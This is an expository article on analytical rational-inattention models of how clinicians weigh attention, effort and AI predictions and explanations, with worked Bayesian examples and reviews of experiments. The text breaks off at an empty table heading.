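# Analytical models of human cognitive limits in AI-assisted decisions: attention, cognitive effort and the value of explanations

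## The problem and the basic terms

Analytical models of AI-assisted decisions mathematically describe a person who has to choose an action, can see a machine's prediction, and has limited attention for the case. Researchers use them to work out when the prediction improves the person's decisions, when it makes them worse, and how adding an explanation affects them.

A clinician must decide whether a chest scan shows a disease. The *state* is whether the patient has the disease, which she cannot observe directly. Her *prior*, written μ, is the probability she assigns to disease before looking closely at the scan, based on the patient's age and symptoms and on how common the disease is in such patients. She revises this probability when she gets new information, such as a closer look at the scan or a machine's prediction, and the revised probability is her *posterior*. She then takes an *action*,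 reporting either disease or no disease. She is the decision maker because she makes the final call, whatever the machine predicts.

She makes a false positive error if she reports disease in a healthy patient, and a false negative error if she reports none in a sick one. If the two errors are equally bad, she does best to report disease whenever its probability exceeds one half. In medicine they rarely are. If a missed disease does nine times the harm of a false alarm, for example, the cut-off falls to 10 per cent. For simplicity, the example below treats the two errors as equally bad.

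### The machine's prediction and Bayes' rule

A machine prediction is the output of a program that has extracted patterns from past cases and applies them to a new one. A very accurate program can still be wrong about a particular patient, because the patterns that sorted past scans may not be the ones that determine the correct diagnosis. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes this with two terms from earlier work. The model decision boundary is the line the program draws between positive and negative scans, and the task decision boundary is the line a correct diagnosis would follow. The prediction is wrong when the two boundaries classify a scan differently. The clinician has different weaknesses. *Human and Machine*, which models how machine predictions affect human decisions, treats the person as flexible and adaptive but limited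 in cognitive capacity.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt represent the machine's imperfection with one number, the machine quality θ. The machine is reliable with probability θ, in which case its prediction matches the state, and with probability 1 − θ its prediction is a coin toss. The clinician cannot tell which type of machine she is using.

How far should a positive prediction move her? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

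P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive)

Suppose that 20 per cent of patients like this one have the disease and that θ is 0.8. The prediction is then right in 90 per cent of cases: the 80 per cent in which the machine is reliable, plus half of the rest. Out of 1,000 such patients, one would expect these counts:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
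| Positive prediction | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Negative prediction | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A positive prediction raises the probability of disease from 20 per cent to 180/260, about 69 per cent. A negative one lowers it to 20/740, just under 3 per cent. Readers who expected 90 per cent after a positive prediction have left out the prior. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones four to one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. For any prior μ and machine quality θ, the posterior after a positive prediction is ½μ(1 + θ) divided by μθ + ½(1 − θ).

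She updates her opinion of the machine by the same rule. A coin toss comes up positive half the time, while a reliable machine would label only a fifth of these patients positive. A positive prediction is therefore mild evidence that the prediction is a coin toss, and the probability that the machine is reliable falls from 80 to about 62 per cent. After a negative prediction, it rises to about 86 per cent. So a surprising prediction both shifts her view of the patient and makes her trust the machine less.

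### Relying too much and too little

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) define overreliance as accepting a wrong AI prediction and underreliance as rejecting a right one. They count the other two outcomes, accepting a right prediction and correcting a wrong one, as appropriate reliance.

In the table, a clinician who follows every prediction makes 100 errors, all of them overreliance. A clinician who ignores the machine, goes by the prior and reports "no disease" for everybody makes 200 errors. Of these, 180 are underreliance (the correct positives she disregarded) and 20 count as overreliance because her reports happen to match the machine's wrong negatives. Overreliance is therefore hard to measure cleanly, since some agreement with wrong advice is pure chance. On a yes-or-no question, someone answering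 at random will agree with half of all wrong predictions. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task with four possible answers partly to reduce that share to a quarter.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report overreliance as a share of the machine's wrong predictions, whereas Boyacı and colleagues compute it as a share of all decisions, so their figures are not directly comparable. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a clinician who always follows it scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 10 per cent on the second. If the machine becomes more accurate, the second figure falls even though her behaviour has not changed.

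Overreliance can result from sound reasoning. If our clinician has only the prior and the prediction, following the machine every time is the best she can do, because 69 per cent is above one half and 3 per cent is below it. She still makes 100 errors under this policy. To make fewer, she needs to know more about either the patient (by studying the scan herself) or the machine (by finding out when its output is a coin toss). Studying the scan takes attention, which is limited. Explanations are meant to help her learn about the machine, and sometimes about the patient too.

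### Kinds of explanation

A prediction without reasons is a black box. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that people who cannot see how a program reached its output have a hard time checking that output against what they know about the field.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes the types of explanation most common in decision support ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Feature attribution marks the parts of the input that contributed most to the prediction. On a scan, this is usually a heatmap with the influential patch of lung in red. An example-based explanation shows comparable past cases with similar outcomes. A counterfactual gives a small change to the input that would have flipped the prediction, for example that the output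 would have been negative if the shadow had been half as wide.

Another kind of explanation is the worked path, which lays out the steps that lead to the answer. In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants had to say which of four exits from a maze was the true one. The machine suggested an exit and gave the route to it, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions. In medicine, a language model can similarly set out its reasoning in steps from the findings to a diagnosis. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment in which radiologists did best with this format.

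These types differ in what they allow a person to check. A route through a maze comes close to a proof, because anyone who traces it can see whether it runs through a wall. A heatmap is much weaker, because it shows which region drove the prediction but not whether the thing in that region is disease. But if the red patch sits on a rib, or on the lettering in the corner of the film, the clinician has good reason to think that this particular prediction is worthless.

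Researchers also distinguish local explanations, which concern a single case, from global ones, which describe how the program works in general. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) found that the type of explanation changed physicians' diagnostic performance on chest X-rays, and their trust in the AI, even when the physicians did not notice. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, 220 physicians took part, 132 of them radiologists; the local explanation pointed to an area of the image, and the global one drew on similar images from earlier exams. The labels are not used consistently, though. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review of what health professionals want from such systems, classifies similar past cases as *local* explanations, along with the important features and the certainty of the output.

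### The puzzle

The hope was that explanations would reduce both errors, underreliance and overreliance. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) sets out the argument that a clinician who understands why the machine's output is positive has less reason to distrust it when it is correct. She can also reject a prediction if the explanation reveals flawed reasoning.

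The evidence so far that explanations help is mixed and mostly underwhelming. Haag pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People with a prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, and people with only the prediction by 0.09 (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.09 means that the average participant with an explanation would beat about 54 per cent of those with only the prediction, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect. Even 0.09 may overstate the benefit. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the advantage was 0.05, which Haag could not distinguish from zero, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

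The evidence from medicine is similar. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that tested whether explanations affect clinicians' performance with a machine. Five reported a gain, six no effect and two a loss. This tally ignores the size and quality of the studies, so it should not carry much weight by itself. A more telling result is that in three studies, clinicians who saw an explanation accepted wrong advice more often than clinicians who did not. Some studies, including Senoner and colleagues', did find clear benefits. But a broader meta-analysis of people working with machines, summarised in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found that the pair did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and that explanations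 did not account for the differences between studies.

An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore the explanations, or that explanations help them catch some wrong predictions but lead them to reject about as many right ones. Haag's measure, the share of correct decisions, cannot distinguish between these cases. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two measured agreement with wrong advice as a separate outcome, though 13 split their analysis by whether the advice was correct.

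Gains in accuracy can also be misleading. When the machine is much more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise accuracy, whether or not it adds understanding. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this problem with the earlier positive findings. For example, a meaningless but impressive heatmap could raise the accuracy of the sceptical clinician in the table above from 80 to 90 per cent by getting her to defer.

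Reading an explanation also takes effort, a factor that researchers have often overlooked, as *Beyond the Black Box* points out. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that helps radiologists judge how far a cancer has spread, the most in-depth explanation earned the strongest trust but also added to cognitive load, psychologists' measure of a task's mental burden. An explanation that doesn't change accuracy could still be worth having because it saves work, and one that improves accuracy could exhaust the clinician. A study that records only correct answers will miss these effects on effort.

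Effort may also explain some of the null results. One account of overreliance is that people habitually judge quickly and intuitively, and take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine deserves trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people choose, more or less sensibly, whether checking is worth the effort. In one earlier experiment, participants estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the ingredients with their calories. Checking that list took about as much work as making the estimate, so many people would probably skip it.

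The two accounts are hard to separate using evidence from "cognitive forcing", in which, for instance, participants must commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Forcing slightly reduced overreliance, with no significant difference in task performance, and participants liked it least. Either account can explain this result, because making someone think first both interrupts a habit and changes the effort involved in deferring. The accounts make different predictions about incentives and difficulty. If overreliance is a choice, it should depend on how much effort checking takes and how large the reward is for a right answer.

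A formal model helps here because the modeller writes down the assumptions (for example, that the clinician updates by Bayes' rule, or that each unit of attention reduces the clinician's payoff by a fixed amount) and derives what they imply for accuracy, reliance and effort together, including in conditions nobody has yet tested. If an experiment contradicts the derivation, at least one assumption is false of the participants, and experimenters can test the assumptions one at a time. Vasconcelos and colleagues took a similar approach with a looser cost-benefit framework. They reasoned that a highlighted route saves more work in a bigger maze, and predicted that it would reduce overreliance in medium and hard mazes but not in easy ones. The reduction appeared only in the hard mazes. This result is compatible with the general idea that people weigh effort against benefit, but it casts doubt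 on a narrower assumption about how much work a highlighted route saves in a medium maze.

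## Limited but flexible attention

To weigh effort against accuracy in one equation, a modeller needs a measure of how much a person has learned. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, like many economists who model attention, use one from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to work out how much information a communication line can carry.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a person is. If the clinician gives disease the probability μ, her entropy is

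H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when she is certain either way and highest at even odds, where it equals 0.693. At a probability of 20 per cent it is 0.500. The unit is the nat, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats into the more familiar bits.

Entropy is closely related to the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to remove uncertainty. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A doctor who asks about the most common disease first, then the next, needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise. The average is 1.75 questions, and the entropy is exactly 1.75 bits. The match is looser when there are only two possibilities. Finding out whether one patient is ill takes one question, but if the probability of illness is 20 per cent, the entropy is only 0.72 bits.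 The doctor can get below one question per patient only by asking about several patients together. Taking patients in pairs and first asking whether both are healthy lowers the average to 0.78 questions per patient.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces entropy. A signal here is anything whose outcome depends on the state, such as the impression the clinician gets from looking at the scan. Some outcomes can increase her entropy, but the average over all possible outcomes is never higher than where she started. Suppose her impression is right 90 per cent of the time, like the machine in the earlier table, and her prior is again 20 per cent. In about a quarter of cases her impression is positive, and she ends up at 69 per cent with an entropy of 0.617. In the rest she ends up at just under 3 per cent with an entropy of 0.124. Her entropy was 0.500 before she looked,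 so a positive impression leaves her less certain. Averaged over all cases, however, her entropy falls to 0.252, so the look provides 0.248 nats of information.

### Paying for information

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, studied people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. In other words, he put a cap on mutual information. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, use a price instead, and most of the models discussed below follow them. The person pays λ for each unit of mutual information and chooses a signal to maximise

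expected payoff of the final action − λ × mutual information

The first term is the gross value of the decision, the second is the cognitive effort, and the difference is the net value.

Attention is *limited* in this model because acquiring information reduces the person's payoff. It is *flexible* because the person can choose any signal, that is, how often each impression arises in each state. In the clinician's case, let a correct report be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let λ be 0.5. The look described above raises her accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, but deducting 0.124 for the information leaves her an expected payoff of 0.776. She would do better not to look and to report "no disease" for everybody, which gives her 0.8.

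She can also choose which errors to avoid, as well as how many. For example, she could search only for signs strong enough to overturn her initial view that the patient is probably healthy. With the best such signal, she catches just under half of the sick patients and raises a false alarm for fewer than 2 per cent of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 patients she makes about 119 errors (107 missed diseases and 13 false alarms, with rounding), compared with 100 errors from the other look (20 and 80). But she needs only about half as much information, and her net value rises to 0.813.

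Matějka and McKay prove that an optimal signal never has two outcomes that lead to the same action, because otherwise the person would have spent effort distinguishing situations that she treats alike. With two actions, the signal therefore needs at most two outcomes, one for each action. Choosing a signal then reduces to choosing how often to take each action in each state.

*Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets λ, the cost per unit of information, as the value the person's attention would have in other tasks. On this interpretation, a clinician with forty scans waiting has a higher λ than an equally skilled colleague with four. λ also depends on the units of the payoff. Matějka and McKay note that multiplying all payoffs by some number has the same effect on behaviour as dividing λ by that number. A high λ can therefore reflect low stakes as well as a hard scan or a tired reader.

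### Two states and two actions

Matějka and McKay's main theorem gives the probability of each action in each state:

P(action | state) = P(action) × e^(payoff/λ) / (the same product, summed over all actions)

P(action) is how often the person takes the action overall, and the payoff is what the action earns in that state. Economists call this form a logit. Although the person is optimising, her choices are partly random because she stops studying before she is certain. For the same payoff, she is more likely to choose an action that looked good beforehand, because its P(action) is higher.

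With only two states, there is a shorter route to the solution, which Dean (2017), in *Rational Inattention*, a set of lecture slides, lays out. Write γ₁ for the clinician's probability of disease when she reports disease, and γ₀ for her probability of disease when she reports none. If a correct report earns 1 in either state, the best signal satisfies

γ₁ / γ₀ = e^(1/λ)  and  (1 − γ₀) / (1 − γ₁) = e^(1/λ)

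Solving the two equations gives

γ₀ = 1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1)  and  γ₁ = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

For λ = 0.5, e^(1/λ) is 7.389, so γ₀ is 0.119 and γ₁ is 0.881. Neither formula contains the prior, so whatever the clinician believed at first, she studies until she is 88.1 per cent sure one way or the other and then reports.

The prior does determine how often she reaches each posterior. Her two posteriors must average out to her prior μ, so the share of patients for whom she reports disease is (μ − γ₀) / (γ₁ − γ₀). At a prior of 20 per cent this is 10.6 per cent. The formula gives a negative number if μ is below γ₀ and a number greater than one if μ is above γ₁. Neither can be a probability, so at those priors she doesn't study at all. For example, a clinician who starts out 95 per cent sure that the patient is healthy is already surer than studying would make her, given the effort it takes.

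The search interval therefore runs from γ₀ to γ₁. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt derive the rest of the solution in *Human and Machine*. Inside the interval:

- accuracy = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1), which is the upper bound of the interval
- effort = λ(H(μ) − φ)
- false positives, as a share of all decisions = (μ(e^(1/λ) + 1) − 1) / (e^(2/λ) − 1)
- false negatives, as a share of all decisions = (e^(1/λ) − μ(e^(1/λ) + 1)) / (e^(2/λ) − 1)

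Here φ is the entropy left after study. The two posteriors are equally far from certainty, so they have the same entropy, and φ equals H(γ₁). *Beyond the Black Box* gives the formula φ = ln(e^(1/λ) + 1) − (1/λ) × e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1). For λ = 0.5, φ is 0.365.

When the prior probability of disease, μ, is outside the interval, the person exerts no effort and acts on the prior. Below the interval, she always reports "no disease" and misses every sick patient, so her accuracy is 1 − μ. Above it, she always reports "disease", so her accuracy is μ.

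These are the values for λ = 0.5:

| Belief before study | Share reported as disease | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 0.20 | 0.106 | 0.881 | 0.013 | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.813 |
| 0.35 | 0.303 | 0.881 | 0.036 | 0.083 | 0.141 | 0.740 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
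| 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.881 | 0.107 | 0.013 | 0.068 | 0.813 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |

Both error rates change linearly with the belief inside the interval. As the belief rises, false positives increase by as much as false negatives fall, so the two rates' sum stays at 0.119 before rounding.

### The shapes of accuracy and effort

The clinician's accuracy depends on her belief, which ranges from 0 to 1. Accuracy is 1 when her belief is 0, falls in a straight line to 0.881 at the lower bound of the search interval, stays flat across the interval, and then climbs back to 1. This curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. So if free information moves her belief up in some cases and down in others, her average accuracy afterwards is at least as high as before. *Human and Machine* uses this property to work out how a machine's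 prediction affects accuracy.

Effort, by contrast, is zero up to the lower bound, rises to a peak of 0.164 at even odds, then falls to zero at the upper bound and stays there. New information can therefore either save effort or add to it. A clinician stops searching if the information moves her belief from 50 per cent to 95 per cent, but starts searching if it moves her belief from 5 per cent to 35 per cent.

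Raising λ narrows the search interval. It runs from 0.018 to 0.982 at λ = 0.25, but only from 0.269 to 0.731 at λ = 1. According to *Human and Machine*, a person with prior μ stops searching when λ reaches 1 / |ln((1 − μ)/μ)|, which is 0.72 for a clinician with a prior of 20 per cent. If her prior is exactly 50 per cent, she always searches at least a little, however high λ is.

Effort equals λ, the effort required per unit of information, times the amount of information the decision-maker acquires. At even odds, it rises from 0.07 when λ is 0.1 to 0.16 when λ is 0.5, then falls to 0.11 when λ is 1. When λ is low, she learns nearly everything with little effort, and when it is high, she acquires hardly any information. Low effort in this model can therefore accompany either excellent or poor decisions.

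The flat floor also depends on the assumption that both kinds of correct report are worth the same. *Human and Machine* proves that when they are not, accuracy varies with the prior. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a missed disease does nine times the harm of a false alarm, with λ still at 0.5 and a missed disease counted as a loss of 1. The search interval then runs from 3 to 22 per cent, around the 10 per cent cut-off. She is right 97 per cent of the time when she reports "no disease", but only 22 per cent of the time when she reports disease. As the prior rises through the interval, she reports disease more often, so her accuracy falls from 97 to 22 per cent. She is still doing the best she can given the harms, but the accuracy curve is no longer convex, so free information can lower the share of correct reports even while it raises her net value.

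### How far the premises hold

In *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) discuss the main objections to the model's premises, including that people often have the wrong prior. They reply that the model doesn't need a correct prior, because someone with a mistaken one can still choose the best signal given her beliefs. But a wrong prior then distorts her attention as well as her conclusion. At λ = 0.5, a clinician who believes that 5 per cent of her patients have the disease won't study their scans, even if the true figure is 20 per cent. The accuracy figures in the table, however, assume a correct prior.

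A deeper objection is that finding the best signal looks harder than reading the scan, so a person with limited attention may be unable to do it. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that the model describes people *as if* they had solved this problem. In a repeated task, a person can work out a good strategy once and reuse it, or arrive at one through experience. Their example is a personnel manager who inspects hundreds of CVs a day and knows which lines to read. They concede that the model fits new and sudden decisions less well, such as where to look when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. By this standard, the model fits a radiologist's routine list of chest scans well and a rare presentation in the emergency room at night poorly.

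The assumption that people can freely choose their signal is stronger than it may seem. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat an example from Sims, in which a prospector can find out whether there is oil underground only by drilling a test well, whatever it costs. The prospector cannot pay less for a less precise test, or choose one that is only good at ruling oil out. A clinician has more choice, but still not a free one. She can choose where to look and for how long, and she can demand stronger evidence before she raises an alarm. But she has only the image in front of her, which may not contain the signal that is optimal in the model. A modeller can add such restrictions, but then loses the simple formulas.

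Economists have disputed the use of entropy as the cost more than any other premise. It is appealing partly because it is convenient, as the short solution above suggests. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, says that the measure follows from a few reasonable axioms but owes its wide use mainly to its success in describing physical communication channels. The argument for applying it to people is that if each yes-or-no question costs the same and the person asks the best possible ones, the total cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy. Both conditions can fail. Someone looking over a scan doesn't choose questions optimally, and certainly doesn't ask about several patients at once.

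Two findings from perception conflict with the entropy cost. In a 1977 experiment by Shaw and Shaw, discussed by Maćkowiak and colleagues, people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unlikely place on the screen. Under the entropy cost, errors should not depend on how likely the place was. The second finding concerns what economists call perceptual distance. It is much harder to tell 49 balls of one colour from 51 than to tell 10 from 90, but the entropy cost is the same for both, because it depends only on the probabilities of the states and not on how similar they look. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that entropy would suit the ball task better if the person could ask somebody knowledgeable which colour was in the majority, since both versions would then take one question.

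### Experimental tests

Experimenters can test whether people choose their attention by weighing its benefit against some cost, separately from whether that cost is measured by entropy. Experiments have generally supported the first idea. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test that assumes no particular form of cost, and found that in simple cases people adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory requires.

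*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023) provides the most detailed evidence. Participants saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose among actions whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. They knew beforehand how likely each number of red balls was. They made many mistakes, even though looking was free and they had unlimited time. If attention had taken no effort, they would have counted the balls and made no mistakes.

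The first of Dean and Neligh's four experiments tests rational inattention against models in which attention is fixed and choices are merely noisy. In those models, adding a new option can never make people choose an old one more often, but with flexible attention it can. Suppose that someone always takes a safe option A, because finding out whether B is slightly better isn't worth the trouble. If the experimenter adds C, which pays a lot in one state and loses a lot in the other, finding out the state becomes worthwhile, and the person will sometimes learn that B is best and choose it. The subjects' choices showed this pattern, which is strong evidence against fixed attention.

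In their second experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct choice between two actions. In what they call an undemanding test, 81 per cent of participants showed no significant violation of the general theory. The entropy cost fitted the choices less well. It implies that, if both actions are equally likely to be correct at the outset, the logarithm of the odds of being right is proportional to the reward. Someone who is right 73 per cent of the time for a reward of 1 should therefore be right 88 per cent of the time for a reward of 2, and 95 per cent for a reward of 3. Participants' accuracy typically rose less than this. Caplin and Dean had found the same weak response in an earlier experiment, reported in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) attributes the poor fit to the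 formula itself, which makes attention equally sensitive to incentives of any size.

The third experiment bears most directly on the flat floor of the accuracy curve. Dean and Neligh varied the prior and checked whether people stopped at the same posteriors each time, as the solution above requires. The results were mixed. Participants showed little sign of neglecting the prior when they chose, which gives some support to the assumption of Bayesian updating, at least when people are told the prior. In the fourth experiment, people were better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, contrary to what the entropy cost predicts. Dean and Neligh conclude that the behaviour is "qualitatively inconsistent" with a cost linear in entropy.

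Other tests have been more favourable to the entropy cost. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) cites an experiment by Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart that confirmed predictions of the entropy cost about who takes part in a transaction, and a study by Dasgupta and Mondria that confirmed predictions using trade data. In a laboratory study published in 2020, Dewan and Neligh found behaviour consistent with some commonly used cost functions but not others.

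Field evidence also suggests that people pay more attention when a decision is close. Dean's slides describe an experiment in the Czech Republic by Bartoš and colleagues, who sent applications for flats and jobs under white, Asian and Roma names. An employer who would reject the average applicant from any group has little reason to read further about an applicant from a group he rates low, because he is unlikely to change his mind. A landlord who would accept the average applicant from any group has more reason to read further about applicants from a group he rates low, because they are closer to his cut-off. Dean and Neligh count the results as support for rational inattention in both markets. The prediction requires only that more precise information costs more, not that the cost is based on entropy.

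### Alternatives to the entropy cost

Much of the two-state solution would survive if the entropy cost were replaced by another *posterior-separable* cost. Costs in this class depend on the average change in some measure of uncertainty between prior and posterior, but the measure need not be entropy. The derivation can be repeated with another symmetric measure in place of H. As long as that measure does not change with the prior, the person still stops at two fixed posteriors, accuracy inside the search interval is constant, the error rates are straight lines and effort is a hump. Only the bounds and the height of the hump change. Being able to choose the measure lets the model match the weak response to incentives, which is why Caplin and Dean proposed such generalised entropies.

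Perceptual distance matters less when there are only two states, because there is only one distinction to draw and a modeller can account for a subtle shadow by giving that scan a higher λ. With three or more states, some pairs look more alike than others, and a single λ can't describe them all. Dean and Neligh therefore assign states to overlapping neighbourhoods and let the cost of telling two states apart depend on how many neighbourhoods they share.

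Their best-fitting models combine neighbourhoods with either a generalised entropy or a nonlinear function of mutual information, and the nonlinear version would change the solution above more. If the cost is mutual information raised to a power greater than one, each further unit costs more than the one before. Matějka and McKay note that the formula for choice probabilities still holds if λ stands for the cost of the last unit. But that cost now varies with the prior. A clinician at even odds has more to learn, so she acquires more information, faces a higher cost for the last unit and stops at a lower accuracy than a clinician at 20 per cent. Accuracy is therefore no longer flat across the search interval but dips around even odds. The region of zero effort also disappears, because the first unit costs almost nothing and it is always worth learning a little. The data do not yet settle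 which version is closer to the truth, so the exact edges of the search interval are less certain than the broader claim that people study most when they are least sure.

The fixed capacity in Sims's original model is an extreme case of a rising information cost, with the cost at zero up to a limit and no information available beyond it. Sims bases this limit, in *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, on people's finite capacity to process information. If the clinician has just enough capacity to reach 88 per cent accuracy at even odds, she reaches 96 per cent at a prior of 20 per cent and makes no errors below about 10 per cent. Her accuracy is also the same whatever the size of the reward. Dean and Neligh's participants did respond to rewards, which counts against a fixed limit for each case. A fixed limit for a whole working day is more plausible, and it gives attention an opportunity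 cost, since attention used on one scan is unavailable for the next.

In resource-rational models, which come mainly from cognitive science, the modeller lists the operations a mind can perform, such as fixating a patch of the image or recalling a similar case, assigns each a penalty and looks for the procedure that does best overall. This can yield predictions about the order in which people look at things and how long they take, which a penalty on mutual information does not. It also removes the assumption that every signal is available. However, the results depend on the list of operations, which the modeller has to justify for each task, and the approach leaves open the old question of how a limited mind finds the best procedure.

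## What a machine prediction does to accuracy and effort

So far the clinician has studied her scans alone. *Human and Machine* adds a machine that does part of the job without any effort from her, and she then decides how much to study them herself. The entropy cost is unchanged, and the two kinds of correct report are again worth the same.

### A machine that can only rule disease out

The evidence on each patient comes in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each is positive or negative, and the patient has the disease only if both are positive. The machine reads X₁ without error but cannot read X₂, and its output takes none of the clinician's attention. For example, the machine could be a program that searches a patient's records for an infection without which the disease never develops.

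A negative output rules out disease. A positive output raises the probability of disease from the prior μ to a higher value μ⁺, but doesn't confirm it, because X₂ may still be negative. Since every sick patient gets a positive output, Bayes' rule implies that a share μ/μ⁺ of all patients get one. After a positive output, the clinician either acts at once or studies the case, which takes effort λ per unit of information.

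If λ = 0.5, her search interval runs from 11.9 to 88.1 per cent. Suppose 10 per cent of her patients have the disease. Without the machine, that probability is below the interval, so she reports "no disease" for everybody and is right 90 per cent of the time. With the machine, a positive output raises the probability to 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 patients, the machine rules out disease in 667. The probability for the other 333 is inside the interval, so she studies their scans until she is 88.1 per cent sure one way or the other. She reports disease for about 79 of them, 70 of whom have it, and misses 30 sick patients.

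Her errors fall from 100 to 40, so her accuracy rises to 96 per cent. But her effort rises from 0 to 0.041, and her false positives rise from none to 0.9 per cent of all decisions. The extra effort is worthwhile by her own standards, since her net value increases from 0.900 to 0.919.

A clinician reports disease more often when she has the machine's prediction, even though the only verdict the machine can give with certainty is "no disease". *Human and Machine* proves that, for any prior probability of disease up to one half, the machine never makes these reports rarer. Above one half, they can become more or less frequent, because a clinician who used to report disease for nearly everybody now has good reason to clear some patients.

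### Why accuracy cannot fall but effort can rise

Advice moves the clinician from her prior belief to one of several posterior beliefs, depending on the advice. In the example, a prior of 10 per cent becomes 0 in two thirds of cases and 30 per cent in the rest, which still averages 10 per cent. The average stays the same for any advice she interprets correctly, because if she expected advice to change her belief on average, she should already have held a different one.

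Average accuracy with the machine is therefore the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points for the two posteriors on the accuracy curve. Because the curve is convex, this line never lies below it, so the machine cannot lower average accuracy.

Net value is also convex, so the machine's prediction cannot lower it on average. This can also be shown without a graph. With the machine, the clinician could still take the same look at the scan as before. The machine's output already gives her part of what that look would show, so on average the look provides no more new information than before and takes no more effort. She may do better by adjusting her look to the machine's output. This argument works for any payoffs, whereas the accuracy result needs equal payoffs and a free choice of signal.

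Effort is the difference between accuracy and net value, and the difference between two convex curves can have almost any shape. Here it is a hump with a flat stretch on either side. Effort with the machine is again the height of a straight line above the prior, this time running from zero effort at a belief of 0 to whatever effort she makes at μ⁺. For λ = 0.5, there are three possibilities once μ⁺ is high enough to matter:

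- If μ⁺ is between 11.9 and 30.6 per cent, the line is above the hump all the way, so the machine adds effort whatever the prior was.
- If μ⁺ is between 30.6 and 88.1 per cent, the line crosses the hump, and the machine adds effort only at low priors. For a μ⁺ of 50 per cent, these are priors below about 19.5 per cent.
- If μ⁺ is above 88.1 per cent, the line lies flat along the bottom. The clinician follows the machine without studying, so her effort cannot rise.

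The formulas in *Human and Machine* give these results for λ = 0.5, with each cell showing the value without the machine and then with it:

| Prior | Belief after a positive | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.950 → 0.950 | 0 → 0 | 0.050 → 0.050 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.900 → 0.960 | 0 → 0.009 | 0.100 → 0.030 | 0 → 0.041 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.900 → 0.989 | 0 → 0.011 | 0.100 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
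| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.881 → 0.964 | 0.005 → 0.018 | 0.114 → 0.018 | 0.029 → 0.049 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.881 → 0.905 | 0.044 → 0.048 | 0.075 → 0.048 | 0.154 → 0.131 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.881 → 0.944 | 0.060 → 0.056 | 0.060 → 0 | 0.164 → 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.900 → 0.953 | 0.100 → 0.047 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the first row, perfectly accurate information has no value because the clinician always reports "no disease". Even after a positive output, she thinks disease is too unlikely to be worth investigating. False negatives don't rise in any row, and *Human and Machine* proves that they never can with this machine. False positives rise in four of the seven rows. A clinician who never reports disease makes no false positives, so anything that leads her to report it sometimes will produce a few.

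### Who ends up working harder

According to *Human and Machine*, the machine adds effort when the person is "most cognitively constrained", for instance by time pressure or multitasking. This sounds backwards, since overloaded people are the ones a machine is supposed to relieve. The example with a prior of 10 per cent and a μ⁺ of 30 per cent shows how it comes about:

| Attention cost λ | Effort without → with | Accuracy without → with |
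|---|---|---|
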